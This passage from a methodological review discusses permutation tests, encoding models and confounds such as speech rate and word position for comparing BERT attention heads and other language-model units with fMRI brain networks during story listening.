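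Many fMRI researchers shuffle blocks of fMRI images. *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026) permutes blocks of 10 successive images because the haemodynamic response is slow. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) does the same and calls it the standard method. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), however, describes permuting predicted fMRI series 10,000 times without mentioning blocks.

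Shuffling blocks of 10 images preserves most of the autocorrelation but breaks it wherever two blocks meet. In the worked example, it would give chance correlations a standard deviation of about 0.106, compared with 0.06 from shuffling single images and a correct value of 0.113. The remaining error would be larger for series that stay high or low for longer than a block, which lasts 15 seconds at a TR of 1.5 seconds.

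Circular shifting moves the whole brain series forward by, say, 60 images and puts the 60 that fall off the end at the beginning. Every image keeps its neighbours except at the join. However, "Pie Man" allows only 281 different shifts, and shifts of 60 and 61 images give nearly the same result. Drawing 5,000 random shifts would repeat the same 281, so the smallest meaningful p-value is 1/282, or 0.0035.

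Phase randomization has no such limit. It uses a Fourier transform to split a series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds the waves back together. The new series has the same autocorrelation as the original, if one treats the end as joined to the beginning, but its peaks are in different places. Li and colleagues did this to the activity of attention heads, with 10,000 randomizations and the formula from Phipson and Smyth. They randomized each head separately because they were testing the correlations between heads. A comparison with the brain should shift the waves of all 128 networks by the same random amounts, to preserve the correlations between the networks.

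In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, along with an unrelated behaviour. A standard regression test found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Tests using circular shifts and phase randomization also gave too many false positives. If a series starts low and ends high, a circular shift puts a sudden jump in the middle, which makes the shifted series a worse match than it should be. Phase randomization forces the end of the new series to meet its beginning, which adds fast fluctuations that the original didn't have.

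The problem is probably milder for the recordings in the BERT study, because the cleaning removed fluctuations with periods longer than 128 seconds. Harris also notes that fMRI series resemble filtered noise more closely than recordings of single neurons do. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* recommends both methods for testing whether listeners respond alike, although it cites a concern that they may still produce too many false positives.

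Scrambling the brain series is safer than scrambling the units' series, because phase randomization assumes that the values are roughly normally distributed and that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. The average of 75 cleaned recordings should come close to meeting both assumptions. A query-key unit is a product of two numbers, so its distribution can be far from normal, and it may not be stationary because its values may jump wherever BERT starts a new segment.

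The start of the story can also produce a correlation that no shifted version contains. Every unit's convolved series starts near zero because no words precede the first image, and this can line up with the brain's reaction to the sudden start of speech. Dropping the first 10 seconds or so, as the intersubject correlation tutorial advises for each stretch of recording, removes most of this effect.

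### A shift test with a guarantee

Yuan and Shou (2024) offer a method with a mathematical guarantee in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. Harris describes the same method under the name "linear shift". It avoids joining the two ends of the series:

1. Remove r images from each end of the unit's series.
2. Slide this shorter series along the complete brain series, from r images too early to r images too late, and calculate the correlation at each of the 2r + 1 positions.
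3. Count the positions where the correlation is at least as high as in the correct alignment, including the correct alignment itself. Call this number B.
4. Calculate u = B/(r + 1), and treat u like a p-value.

The divisor is r + 1 rather than 2r + 1 because neighbouring positions give similar correlations, so they don't count as separate random draws. Yuan and Shou proved that, with r + 1, the false positive rate never exceeds the chosen level as long as the brain series is stationary. In Harris's simulations with r = 19, the method gave false positives in 2.7 and 2.9 per cent of cases at a nominal level of 5 per cent.

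With this method, one seven-minute story can't provide very strong evidence for a single pairing without further assumptions. With r = 19, the correct alignment must beat all 38 others to reach u = 0.05, and 244 of the 282 images remain for calculating each correlation. To reach 0.01, r has to be 99, which leaves only 84 images.

Researchers can also test a pairing by mismatching whole stories, which Harris calls a session permutation test. They add up the correlations between a head and a brain network over several stories, then repeat the calculation with each story's text matched to the recordings of a different story. Five stories can be arranged in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. The two stories in the BERT study allow only two arrangements, but the 27 stories in the Narratives collection allow many more.

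Mismatching the stories also preserves patterns common to all of them, such as having a beginning and perhaps listeners' gradual loss of interest, so a pairing that depends on those patterns won't look significant. The researcher would need to use the same maps to extract the networks for every story and cut the series to the same length.

### Repeating the search in every round

Whichever method a researcher uses to scramble the data, each round has to repeat the whole search for the best match. For the BERT study, a reasonable test would go as follows:

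1. Correlate all 9,216 units with all 128 networks and record each unit's highest correlation. If strong negative correlations also count as matches, use absolute values here and below.
2. Scramble all the networks together, for instance by phase randomization.
3. Calculate the complete table again and record each unit's new highest correlation, whichever network it belongs to. Also record the highest correlation in the whole table.
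4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 10,000 times.
5. Calculate each unit's p-value as (b + 1)/(m + 1), where b is the number of rounds in which its scrambled maximum was at least as high as its real one.

The p-values from step 5 take account of the choice among 128 networks, but not of the number of units. The highest correlations in the whole table take account of both. If a unit's real correlation exceeds 95 per cent of them, the researcher can call that unit significant with at most a 5 per cent chance of making any false claim in the entire study. This also avoids the extremely small p-values that Bonferroni requires for each unit. But the threshold is high. In the worked example, the largest of 1.2 million chance correlations would be above 0.5.

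Each round amounts to one matrix multiplication with about 330 million products, so an ordinary computer can finish 10,000 rounds in minutes.

The scrambled data can also correct a bias in the choice of anchor. Networks differ in how slowly their activity changes, and a slow network has larger chance correlations with slow units. Suppose a unit has a correlation of 0.33 with network A and 0.40 with network B, and that the standard deviations of their chance correlations are 0.11 and 0.16. The correlation with A is 3 standard deviations above zero and the correlation with B is 2.5, so ranking the networks by number of standard deviations would make A the anchor, even though B has the higher correlation. Without this correction, a slow network could become the most common anchor in a story just because it is slow.

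### Testing an anchor on another story

A simpler way to deal with selection is to choose the anchor using one story and measure its correlation on another. In the worked example, an unrelated unit and the anchor chosen for it in "Pie Man" would have an average correlation of 0.29 in that story. Their average correlation in "Shapes" would be zero, because the choice of anchor did not depend on data from that story.

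Liu and colleagues could have done this with the data they had, since the networks' maps are the same for both stories. The test is easier to pass than checking whether a unit has the same anchor in both stories, because the chosen network only has to correlate with the unit in the same direction as before. The two stories also had different listeners, so a pair that passes has held up with new people as well as a new text.

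With 270 images and the smoothing from the example, a single pair would need a correlation of about 0.19 in "Shapes" to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Many real but weak relationships would fall short. The average over all 9,216 units is a more sensitive measure of whether the method works at all. Because many units have similar series, the researcher can't treat them as 9,216 separate pieces of evidence, but can scramble the "Shapes" recordings repeatedly and recalculate the average each time.

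Splitting one story in half is the second-best option. Each half of "Pie Man" has 141 images, which raises the threshold for a single pair to about 0.26. The haemodynamic response to the end of the first half continues into the second, so the researcher should leave out about 20 seconds between the halves.

Cross-validation fits a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but slow drifts can connect the two parts. Harris tested this method on simulated neurons that were unrelated to behaviour. When the training and test data were randomly chosen time points, the neurons seemed to predict behaviour in 100 per cent of simulations. With continuous blocks, this fell to 54 per cent for a behaviour that switched between two states, but only to 92 per cent for one that drifted. A held-out score from the same story therefore needs its own permutation test that preserves the autocorrelation.

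### Listeners, untrained models and scrambled stories

Scrambling the brain series in time can show that a correlation is unlikely to be an accident of timing. Other comparisons address different hypotheses.

| What the researcher changes | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|
| The timing of the brain series | The unit and the network vary independently over time |
| Which story's recordings go with which text | The match is no better for the right story than for a wrong one |
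| Which listeners enter the average | The anchor depends on who happened to be in the scanner |
| The model's trained weights, replaced with random ones | Training contributes nothing to the match |
| The order of the words the model receives | Context and sentence structure contribute nothing |
| The order of the words the listeners hear | A coherent story contributes nothing |

To resample the listeners, the researcher draws 75 people with replacement from the original 75, averages their recordings and finds each unit's anchor again. If a unit's anchor is the language network in 950 of 1,000 draws, its label is stable. If the anchor is the language network in 400 draws and the default mode network in 350, the label is unstable. The researcher has to draw whole listeners rather than individual images. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* notes that autocorrelation makes it invalid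 to swap images within one person, but that treating different people as interchangeable may still be reasonable.

Agreement between listeners can't rule out that a unit's activity lined up with the brain response by chance. All 75 people heard the same story, so their shared response is the same in every sample of listeners. A unit that matched it by coincidence would therefore match it in nearly every sample. The same limitation applies to any test that only checks whether an effect is consistent across people, including the group test in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*. Showing that the match wasn't a coincidence requires more stories, because adding listeners only makes the shared response clearer.

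An untrained model, a BERT with random weights, receives the same words at the same times, and its units still respond differently to different words and positions. If its units match the brain as well as the trained ones do, the matches don't depend on anything the model learned. The researcher should use several sets of random weights and run the full search on each. Comparing each model with its own scrambled data also helps, because the trained model's units may change more slowly and so have larger correlations by chance.

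Scrambling the whole text given to the model would change which words belong to which fMRI image, and that alone might remove the match. A cleaner test keeps each image's words in place and scrambles only the words before them. If a unit still correlates with its network, the correlation doesn't require a meaningful context.

The shuffled-story recordings that Liu and colleagues called for would need careful interpretation. According to *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, when researchers shuffle a story word by word, only areas that process short stretches of sound, such as the early auditory cortex, still respond alike in different listeners. The default mode network would lose most of its shared response, so its correlation with every unit would fall, even with units that have nothing to do with the plot. Networks that still respond consistently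 to the shuffled version would be more informative.

In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) applied many controls at once, including circular shifts, random features with the same autocorrelation as the real ones, and shuffled word order. The study used eight small language models and several sets of brain recordings, two of them from electrodes inside the brain. The models' features often predicted brain activity better than chance. But for the two sets of electrode recordings, they met the criterion for beating the controls in only 16 per cent of the combinations of model, layer, recordings and measure (67 of 432).

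That criterion is strict because Jia compared each model with whichever control did best. The best of several noisy controls tends to score too high, for the same reason that the best of 128 networks does. The 16 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to the BERT study, which used different recordings and a different method, but it is far below the 99 per cent of units that passed the test there.

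## Predicting brain activity from whole heads or groups of units

A single time series can miss much of what an attention head does. In BERT-base, each head outputs 64 numbers per word, and a brain area may respond to a combination of them or to information spread over several heads. Encoding models, which are regressions that predict brain activity from many features at once, can detect such combinations. Researchers score these models on recordings they did not use to fit them.

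In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used encoding models to study all 144 heads of BERT-base. The recordings came from 63 people in the Narratives collection, of whom 45 heard one story of about 13 minutes and 18 heard two shorter ones. They call the head output a "transformation".

### How an encoding model works

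For one brain area, the predicted activity at image t is a weighted sum of the features:

ŷₜ = w₁xₜ₁ + w₂xₜ₂ + w₃xₜ₃ + …

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared error as small as possible. With more features than images, it can reproduce any recording perfectly, including the noise. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty on large weights. It minimises

Σₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

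A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. Researchers choose λ by trying several values within the data they use for fitting.

Kumar and colleagues fitted 36,864 weights per brain area to about 360 images. The 144 head outputs contain 9,216 numbers, and the regression received four copies of each, delayed by one, two, three and four images. These copies replace the standard haemodynamic response curve by letting the regression give more weight to later copies for areas that respond late.

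The regression also included simple features of the speech, namely the number of words and speech sounds in each image, which sounds occurred, and whether the image was silent. If these had the same λ as the head outputs, a penalty strong enough for 36,864 weights would suppress their weights too. The head outputs would then take over the job of predicting how the brain responds to fast or slow speech. Banded ridge regression avoids this by giving each group of features its own penalty:

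λ₁ × (sum of squared head weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared speech-rate weights) + …

For each listener and brain area, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each image, give BERT the words from that image and the preceding 30 seconds, about 100 tokens in all. Average each head's output over the image's own words.
2. Make the delayed copies and add the speech features.
3. Divide the recording into three continuous segments. Fit the weights on two of them, choosing the penalties by further cross-validation within those two.
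4. Predict the activity in the remaining segment from the head outputs alone, without the speech features.
5. Correlate the prediction with the recording. Repeat with each segment as the test, and average the three correlations.

Kumar and colleagues did this for 1,000 small parcels of the cortex and expressed the scores as a share of the noise ceiling. They focused on ten regions, from the early auditory cortex to areas involved in following the plot of a story.

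### Head outputs predict as well as layer outputs

Most earlier studies had used the layer output, the vector a token carries from one layer to the next. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the head outputs, combining all 12 layers in each case, and found no significant difference in any of the ten regions. In every region except the middle frontal gyrus, both predicted brain activity better than a list of the parts of speech and grammatical relations in each fMRI image. None of the features predicted activity in the early visual cortex, as expected for people listening to a story.

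Head outputs distinguish the moments of a story in much the same way as layer outputs do, even though they contain only what a head brings in from the words it attends to. This may help explain why they predict brain activity so well. Kumar and colleagues used each set of features to measure how different each pair of images was. The two sets of differences had rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.82 in the two groups of recordings. Equal prediction scores for head and layer outputs are therefore weak evidence that the brain performs anything like the computation in a head.

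The head outputs also had higher autocorrelation than the layer outputs, so a null distribution built for layer outputs would be too lenient for head outputs.

Another test used only the length of each head's output, one number per head. These lengths correlated at about 0.8 with the rate of words and speech sounds, so a head could match an auditory network just because both follow how fast the speaker talks. Some of this correlation probably comes from images without words, which Kumar and colleagues set to zero. A researcher who uses lengths should drop those images and remove the effect of word rate from each series before any pairing.

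Even when the regression included speech rate, the lengths predicted activity in temporal language areas better than GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context, did. One number per head can therefore carry useful information. In the angular gyrus, however, the full outputs predicted activity significantly better than the lengths did.

Kumar and colleagues tested significance across listeners, so their result could still be a coincidence specific to one story. They scored on a separate segment, which gives some protection against this.

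### Two components and look-back distance

To find out how much each head contributes to predicting each of 192 language parcels, Kumar and colleagues averaged the parcels' fitted weights over listeners and stories. For each parcel, they then calculated the length of each head's part of the weight vector, which gave a profile of 144 numbers, one per head. They used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the differences between these profiles. Two components accounted for 92 per cent of the variance.

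As a control, they shuffled the weights across the heads of each layer, creating "pseudo-heads" that mixed dimensions from different heads. Two components then accounted for only 17 per cent. The original structure therefore seems to depend on how BERT groups its dimensions into heads. A repeat of this control would need to apply the same shuffle to every parcel, because separate shuffles would also destroy similarity between parcels that is unrelated to heads.

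The small number of components is a problem for anchoring. If two numbers describe nearly all the differences between language parcels, dozens of overlapping language networks can't provide dozens of distinct labels for heads. However, the profiles use only the length of each weight vector, not its direction, so two parcels could have the same profile while relying on different content from the same heads.

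Across the 144 heads, the second component had a correlation of 0.65 with look-back distance, or how far back in the text a head attends. Kumar and colleagues measured this by multiplying each attention weight on an earlier word by the distance to that word in tokens. Heads with a longer look-back had larger weights in prefrontal and left anterior temporal parcels and smaller weights in posterior temporal parcels. This fits earlier evidence that the prefrontal and left anterior temporal areas integrate information over longer periods. In GPT-2, look-back distance correlated most strongly with the first component (0.77).

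A head's layer was less important. In BERT, the layer's highest correlation was 0.45, with the ninth component, which accounts for well under 1 per cent of the variance.

The look-back result is probably the best evidence that differences between heads correspond to differences between brain areas. It is less useful for labelling heads, because look-back distance is calculated directly from the attention weights. Kumar and colleagues used this known property of the heads to interpret a pattern in the brain, not the reverse. Look-back may also matter little for overall scores. In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) found only minimal differences in brain prediction between three types of language model that integrate context in different ways.

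A head can have a large regression weight even if its output is unrelated to brain activity. Suppose a brain network's activity is a signal s. Head A has the series s + n, where n is unrelated to s, and head B has the series n. The network's activity then equals A − B, so an ordinary regression gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1, although B is uncorrelated with the network and only cancels the n in A. Redundancy can instead make weights smaller. If two heads have identical outputs, ridge regression divides the weight between them, so each looks less important than it would alone.

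### Heads and grammatical relations

For a more specific comparison, Kumar and colleagues gave each head two scores. The brain score measures how well the head predicts activity in a region after the weights for all the other heads are removed. The grammar score measures how accurately a classifier can tell from the head's output whether the words heard during an fMRI image include a particular grammatical relation, such as a direct object. They correlated the two scores across the 144 heads for each of 12 relations and ten regions. A high correlation for direct objects, for example, means that heads with more information about direct objects also tend to predict that region better.

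The results varied by region:

| Region | Relations with a clear correspondence |
|---|---|
| Posterior temporal cortex | Direct objects, objects of prepositions, clauses that complete a verb ("He says *you like to swim*") |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | Only clauses that complete a verb |
| Angular gyrus and middle frontal gyrus | Many relations |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Virtually none |

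When Kumar and colleagues shuffled dimensions across heads or used an untrained BERT, no significant correlations remained. The correspondence therefore depends on training and on the division into heads. GPT-2's correlations were generally stronger but differed less between regions. The weak result for Broca's area is surprising because neuroscientists have long associated the area with grammar. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the stories may have been too simple in structure, the parcels may have located the area imprecisely, or the area may be more involved in speaking than listening.

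A head can get a high grammar score without computing the relation, because the classifier only has to detect that the relation occurs somewhere in the image, and often the words alone are enough for that. "Of", for instance, is nearly always a preposition. Head 11 in the first layer reached an accuracy of 0.85 on prepositions, where chance is 0.5. Head 1 in layer 3 had the best score for determiners, subjects and the particles of verbs such as "shut down".

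The significance test is also somewhat lenient. It shuffles scores among all 144 heads, as if they were interchangeable, but heads in the same layer receive the same input. If some layers have higher brain scores and higher grammar scores for unrelated reasons, the two scores will correlate across heads. Shuffling only within layers would rule out this explanation.

Kumar and colleagues did not find "a direct one-to-one mapping between attention heads, linguistic dependencies ...". Researchers could not discover the lack of such a mapping with an anchoring rule, because it always assigns each unit to one network. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest describing a head by its position on a few gradients, such as look-back distance, and by its scores for several regions. Some heads might still belong with a single network, but researchers would need to show this for each one.

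### Groups of feed-forward units

Several researchers from the BERT study also moved away from single units in *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, which predicts each voxel from the 64 typical time series of a model's feed-forward units. It covers BERT and three generations of Llama and uses the "Shapes" recordings. It applies an L1 penalty so that each voxel's prediction depends on only a few series.

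The typical series accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in BERT's units and about 50 per cent in each Llama model's units. The paper assigns each unit to the series with the largest weight for that unit, and the series then connects the unit to a brain map. This is still a form of anchoring, with the series as an extra step between unit and map.

The extra step makes labels for individual units unreliable. If a unit has a correlation of 0.7 with its typical series, and that series has a correlation of 0.3 with the language network, the correlation between the unit and the network could be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.89. The method can describe what a group of units has in common, but researchers still have to compare a unit with the brain directly to label it.

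The paper reports that Llama's series reconstructed brain activity better than BERT's. However, it tested the reconstruction on the same recordings it used for fitting. With 270 independent images, an ordinary regression on 64 unrelated series would explain about 24 per cent of the variance by chance, and haemodynamic smoothing would raise that figure. The L1 penalty lowers it by an amount that depends on the data. Without a held-out segment or a simulation, the scores are hard to judge.

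A second claim is that more advanced models are organised more like the brain, with a better balance between diversity and specialisation. Part of the evidence comes from the series that pair increased visual activity with decreased language activity. The correlations between these series had a standard deviation of 0.21 in BERT and only 0.02 in Llama 3. But BERT had five such series, which give ten correlations, while Llama 3 had three, which give only three correlations, and the standard deviation of three numbers can easily be small by chance.

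The paper acknowledges that it used one story and the same number of typical series for every model, although Llama has 14 times as many units as BERT. Repeating the analysis with different numbers of series, and testing each map on a second story, would show whether the trend from BERT to Llama 3 is real.

### Which part of a head predicts best

Attention weights are the most direct record of which words a head connects. Lamarre and colleagues used them to predict brain activity two years before the study of head outputs. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* reused their procedure and describes how to construct the features. For each head, the procedure averages the attention that each word receives from all the words in the passage. It uses the attention received because the weights a word gives out always add up to 1. Each word supplies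 one feature per head, so a 20-word passage gives 2,880 features in BERT-base.

In six people reading stories, these features predicted activity in much of the frontal and temporal cortex. Lamarre and colleagues found that the features predicted better than word vectors without context in most of these areas, and better than contextual vectors in some. The middle layers gave the best predictions. But attention weights contain some information about the words themselves. If a head attends mainly to nouns, for example, its weights show where the nouns are. Better prediction than word vectors without context therefore suggests, but does not establish, that these areas integrate context.

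Parra, who found attention weights only marginally useful, also tested how much head outputs depend on word order. Parra used 16 language models and removed position information by setting the vectors that encode it to zero. In models like BERT, which use the words on both sides, head scores fell markedly. In models that use only earlier words, scores were low and flat without position information, and restoring it improved some heads much more than others.

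A drop in a head's score after position information is removed doesn't show that the head specializes in word order. The models had learned to work with position information, so removing it without retraining disrupts many computations at once. A head's score might fall because its input has become abnormal, even if the head does nothing with word order. Parra also combined voxels from all the language regions, so the head scores can't show which region a head resembles.

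Parra's recordings have an advantage over recordings made during stories because each of the 243 sentences has a single brain response, so slow drifts within a story can't produce a match. The study also included three models trained on protein sequences, whose scores were at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the weakest language model. These scores show that being a large transformer isn't enough to predict the brain responses well. The protein models are a less demanding control than an untrained BERT, because a model built for amino acids can't represent English words properly.

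In *The Mind's Transformer*, Chen and Sivakumar (2026) made the broadest comparison so far. They divided each transformer layer into 13 intermediate states, including the queries, keys, values and outputs of the heads, and tested them in 21 models with 270 million to 123 billion parameters. The recordings came from 49 people listening to an English audiobook of *The Little Prince* in nine runs. Chen and Sivakumar averaged the recordings across listeners, fitted a ridge regression for each voxel on eight runs, and tested it on the ninth.

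Early attention states tended to be the best predictors of voxels in auditory areas, and feed-forward states of voxels in higher language areas. Across the brain, head outputs were the best predictors for 14 per cent of voxels, while the layer input, which many earlier studies had used, was best for only 2 per cent.

Counting how many voxels each state predicts best exaggerates the differences between states, as counting anchors does. Over 90 per cent of voxels in the language network had a better predictor than the layer input, but choosing the best state for each voxel raised the average correlation there only from 0.433 to 0.450. The gain in the auditory cortex was larger, from 0.407 to 0.475. Some improvement would occur by chance with 13 states to choose from.

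Much of that gain came from queries after rotary position encoding, which were the best predictor in 74 per cent of auditory voxels, compared with 8 per cent for the same queries before rotation. In the language network, the unrotated queries were the best predictor more often than the rotated ones, in 19 per cent of voxels compared with 10. Chen and Sivakumar describe the auditory result as the first neurobiological validation of rotary encoding.

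A simpler explanation is possible. The rotation makes each query depend on its word's position in the text, so the regression can model any change that recurs in every run, such as a declining response as listeners get used to the voice, even if the brain does nothing like rotary encoding. A good test would be to apply the same rotation to random word vectors and measure how well they predict activity in the auditory cortex.

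### How much layers and context matter

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same English recordings, plus recordings of 35 people who heard the same book in Mandarin and 28 who heard it in French. They predicted activity in 416 brain areas from each layer of a multilingual BERT, again testing on a held-out run. The model predicted activity in a similar set of areas in all three languages, but most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most areas. This contradicts earlier reports, including that of Kumar and colleagues, that deeper layers correspond to higher brain areas.

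The layers' representations became less similar the further apart the layers were, but their brain scores stayed about the same. Different representations can therefore predict brain activity about equally well, so we can't tell from a good score which stage of the model resembles a brain area.

Yang and colleagues also found that contextual vectors did not consistently predict brain activity better than static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. This may be partly because they gave the model only one sentence at a time, averaging 15 words, whereas Kumar and colleagues supplied 30 seconds of speech. In a single sentence, there would usually be no token 30 positions back for a head to attend to.

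Results for layers can't be assumed to hold for heads, because a layer's output accumulates information from all the layers below it. Kumar and colleagues found that scores varied about twice as much from one layer to the next for head outputs as for layer outputs. In *Interpretability tools reveal what components of NLP models drive similarity*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2022) found large differences between heads within a single layer, and some heads scored higher than the whole layer.

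Representational similarity analysis needs no regression. The researcher calculates how much a head's representations of each pair of text passages differ, does the same for brain activity, and correlates the two sets of differences. Because this method fits no weights, a whole layer can score lower than one of its heads if the other heads add irrelevant variation. A regression could give those heads small weights.

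### Splitting units into features

A head or a dimension may also be the wrong thing to label if it mixes several unrelated kinds of information. Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, are designed to separate such mixtures. They rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few features from a list of thousands, and many of these features have a meaning a person can describe.

*Back to the Feature* (2026) applies this to recordings made with electrodes on the brain's surface as people listened to a story. With the original dimensions of the language model's vectors, different brain areas seemed to depend on much the same information. After a sparse autoencoder separated the features, an encoding model with an L1 penalty selected different ones for the superior temporal gyrus and the inferior frontal gyrus, and for the periods before and after the start of a word.

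This suggests another way to interpret the two components in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Language areas may seem to relate to heads in similar ways because each head mixes information that the areas treat differently. If so, researchers could find more specific matches by applying a sparse autoencoder to the head outputs and comparing the resulting features with brain activity.

Grammar may not be the most promising place to look for matches between heads and brain areas. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) separates each layer of GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into 16,000 to 32,000 features. On their own, features related to meaning recovered 94 per cent of the best prediction score. Grammatical features might still recover more than the remaining 6 per cent, because features of different kinds overlap in what they predict. But the result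 suggests that a head may match a language area through the topics it carries, even if it also follows a grammatical relation.

### Choosing between correlation and regression

Correlation and regression can lead to different labels for the same head. In the earlier example, head A has a correlation of 0.71 with the network if s and n vary equally, and head B has a correlation of zero. Anchoring would correctly leave B unlabelled but would not show that the two heads together predict the network perfectly. A regression would show this, but a researcher who read its weights as labels would wrongly associate B with the network.

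| | Correlating one unit with one network | Encoding model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the unit | One series captures what it does | A weighted sum of its features can capture what matters |
| Assumption about the response | Usually a standard haemodynamic curve | Can fit different delays for different areas |
| What it can miss | Information spread over dimensions or heads | Which of several similar heads is responsible |
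| Main source of false matches | Picking the largest of many correlations | Flexible weights that exploit speech rate, position or slow drifts |
| Data required | No separate data for fitting, but a second story to test the choice | Enough data to fit the weights and test them separately |
| Best use | Checking a few series chosen in advance | Testing whether a head contains information about a network |

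Correlation is reasonable when the researcher wants to compare a specific series, such as a head's look-back distance at each moment, with the activity of a small number of well-defined networks. It is a poor way to search through thousands of arbitrary dimensions. The results are easy to inspect, because the researcher can plot the two series and see which passages produce the match.

For most studies of attention heads, an encoding model is the better starting point because it can use the head's whole output instead of one arbitrary dimension. A good score means only that information in the head can predict the brain network's activity. It doesn't show that the head's overall activity follows the network's, or that later layers of the language model use that information.

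The two methods can also work together. A researcher with several stories could proceed as follows:

1. Fit a separate encoding model for each head and each network on some of the stories, with the speech features in their own bands. With 144 heads and 17 atlas networks, this takes 2,448 models.
2. On the remaining stories, use the fitted weights to combine the head's 64 numbers into one series, and correlate it with the network's activity.
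3. Divide each correlation by the network's noise ceiling, leaving out networks whose ceiling is close to zero. Otherwise, networks with cleaner recordings would win too often.
4. Keep the whole row of 17 scores for each head, and assign a single label only if one network leads clearly on several stories.

Fitting each head separately measures what it contains, including information it shares with other heads. To measure what only that head provides, the researcher can use the method by which Yang and colleagues separated the contributions of two layers:

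unique contribution = R²(all heads) − R²(all heads except this one)

Here R² is the share of variance that the model predicts in held-out recordings. For most heads the difference will probably be close to zero, because the other 143 heads can supply almost any information that one head contains. A head that scores high on its own but contributes nothing unique may still deserve a label, though other heads probably deserve the same one.

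## Ruling out simpler explanations of a real correlation

A unit and a brain network can correlate in every story and every group of listeners just because both follow a simple feature of the story, such as speech rate. The lengths of BERT's head outputs correlate with speech rate at about 0.8. If speech rate correlated with an auditory network at 0.5, those lengths would correlate with the network at about 0.4 even if nothing else connected them. That is almost as high as the correlations of the best pairs in the BERT study.

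Tests against chance can't detect this problem, because the correlation isn't due to chance. Testing the anchor on a second story doesn't help either, since listeners respond to fast speech in both. The researcher has to measure the simple features and check how much of the correlation remains after controlling for them. The procedure Liu and colleagues describe doesn't include this step.

### How simple features enter a unit's series

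Averaging over the tokens of an image might seem to remove word rate, but in the BERT study it doesn't. Suppose that the tokens in an image are independent, with an average query number of μ_q and an average key number of μ_k in some dimension, and that a token's own query and key numbers have a covariance of c. With m tokens in the image, the expected value of the unit is

μ_qμ_k + c/m

The second term comes from the m products, out of m², that pair a token with itself. If c is 1, this term is 0.5 for an image with two tokens and 0.17 for an image with six, so the unit's value falls when the speaker talks faster. Summing the tokens' vectors instead of averaging them creates a more direct dependence on speech rate, because the sum grows with the number of words.

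Even if the researcher drops images without words, punctuation can still indicate pauses, because speakers tend to pause at commas and full stops. A unit that responds to punctuation could therefore match any network whose activity changes when the speaker pauses. This may matter for "Shapes", where Liu and colleagues found more units involving punctuation than in "Pie Man".

BERT never receives the sound, so its activity can follow loudness only because loudness is related to the words. Speakers usually stress nouns and verbs more than articles, and their voices often drop at the end of a sentence. A unit that responds to nouns will therefore tend to follow loudness a little, and so will the auditory cortex.

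Word frequency is harder to avoid, because a model's vectors for rare and common words differ from the first layer on. Rare words are also longer on average and take more effort to understand. Frequency doesn't need to be controlled for if the claim is that a unit tracks how difficult words are, but it does if the claim is that the unit combines words into phrases.

Brain activity also changes with the time since the story began. Antonello and colleagues reported in 2023 that fMRI recordings made during stories contain a position signal in about the first 100 seconds, and they left those images out of their tests. In "Pie Man", 100 seconds is 67 of the 282 images. BERT adds a position vector to every token, so its units can easily produce a similar signal.

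Slow drift can come from the scanner or from changes in the listeners' alertness. Filtering removed the slowest fluctuations from the "Pie Man" recordings, but those lasting a minute or two remain, and the seven-minute story contains only a few of them.

The cuts between BERT's text segments can make a position-sensitive unit look stable across stories. They come after 41 and 79 per cent of the tokens in "Pie Man" and after 38 and 76 per cent in "Shapes", so the unit's series will have nearly the same sawtooth shape in both. If the listeners' attention also follows a similar course in both stories, the unit could keep its anchor for that reason alone.

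A 30-second sliding window removes the cuts but introduces another confound, speech rate, because the position number of the current words then equals the number of tokens the speaker produced in the last 30 seconds. Giving the model a fixed number of preceding tokens avoids this.

### Shuffled and contiguous test sets

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the recordings used in an influential 2021 study to find out how much such features contribute to published results. The 2021 study, by Schrimpf and colleagues, compared 43 models and found that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and even untrained transformers predicted it surprisingly well.

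| Dataset | Recording | People | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | fMRI | 10 | 168 short passages, read one sentence at a time |
| Fedorenko | Electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words, read one word at a time |
| Blank | fMRI | 5 | Eight stories, heard |

Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign individual samples to the training and test sets regardless of order. The second sentence of a passage could be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Because brain activity changes slowly, the response to the second sentence resembles the responses to its neighbours, whatever the sentences mean. If the model gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors, this resemblance can help a regression predict the test responses.

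Hadidi and colleagues showed how serious the problem is by building features that encode only which passage a sentence comes from and where it falls in that passage, with no information about its words. Nearby sentences in a passage have similar values, while the values for different passages are unrelated. With shuffled splits, GPT-2 XL did not predict brain activity significantly better than these features in any of the three datasets.

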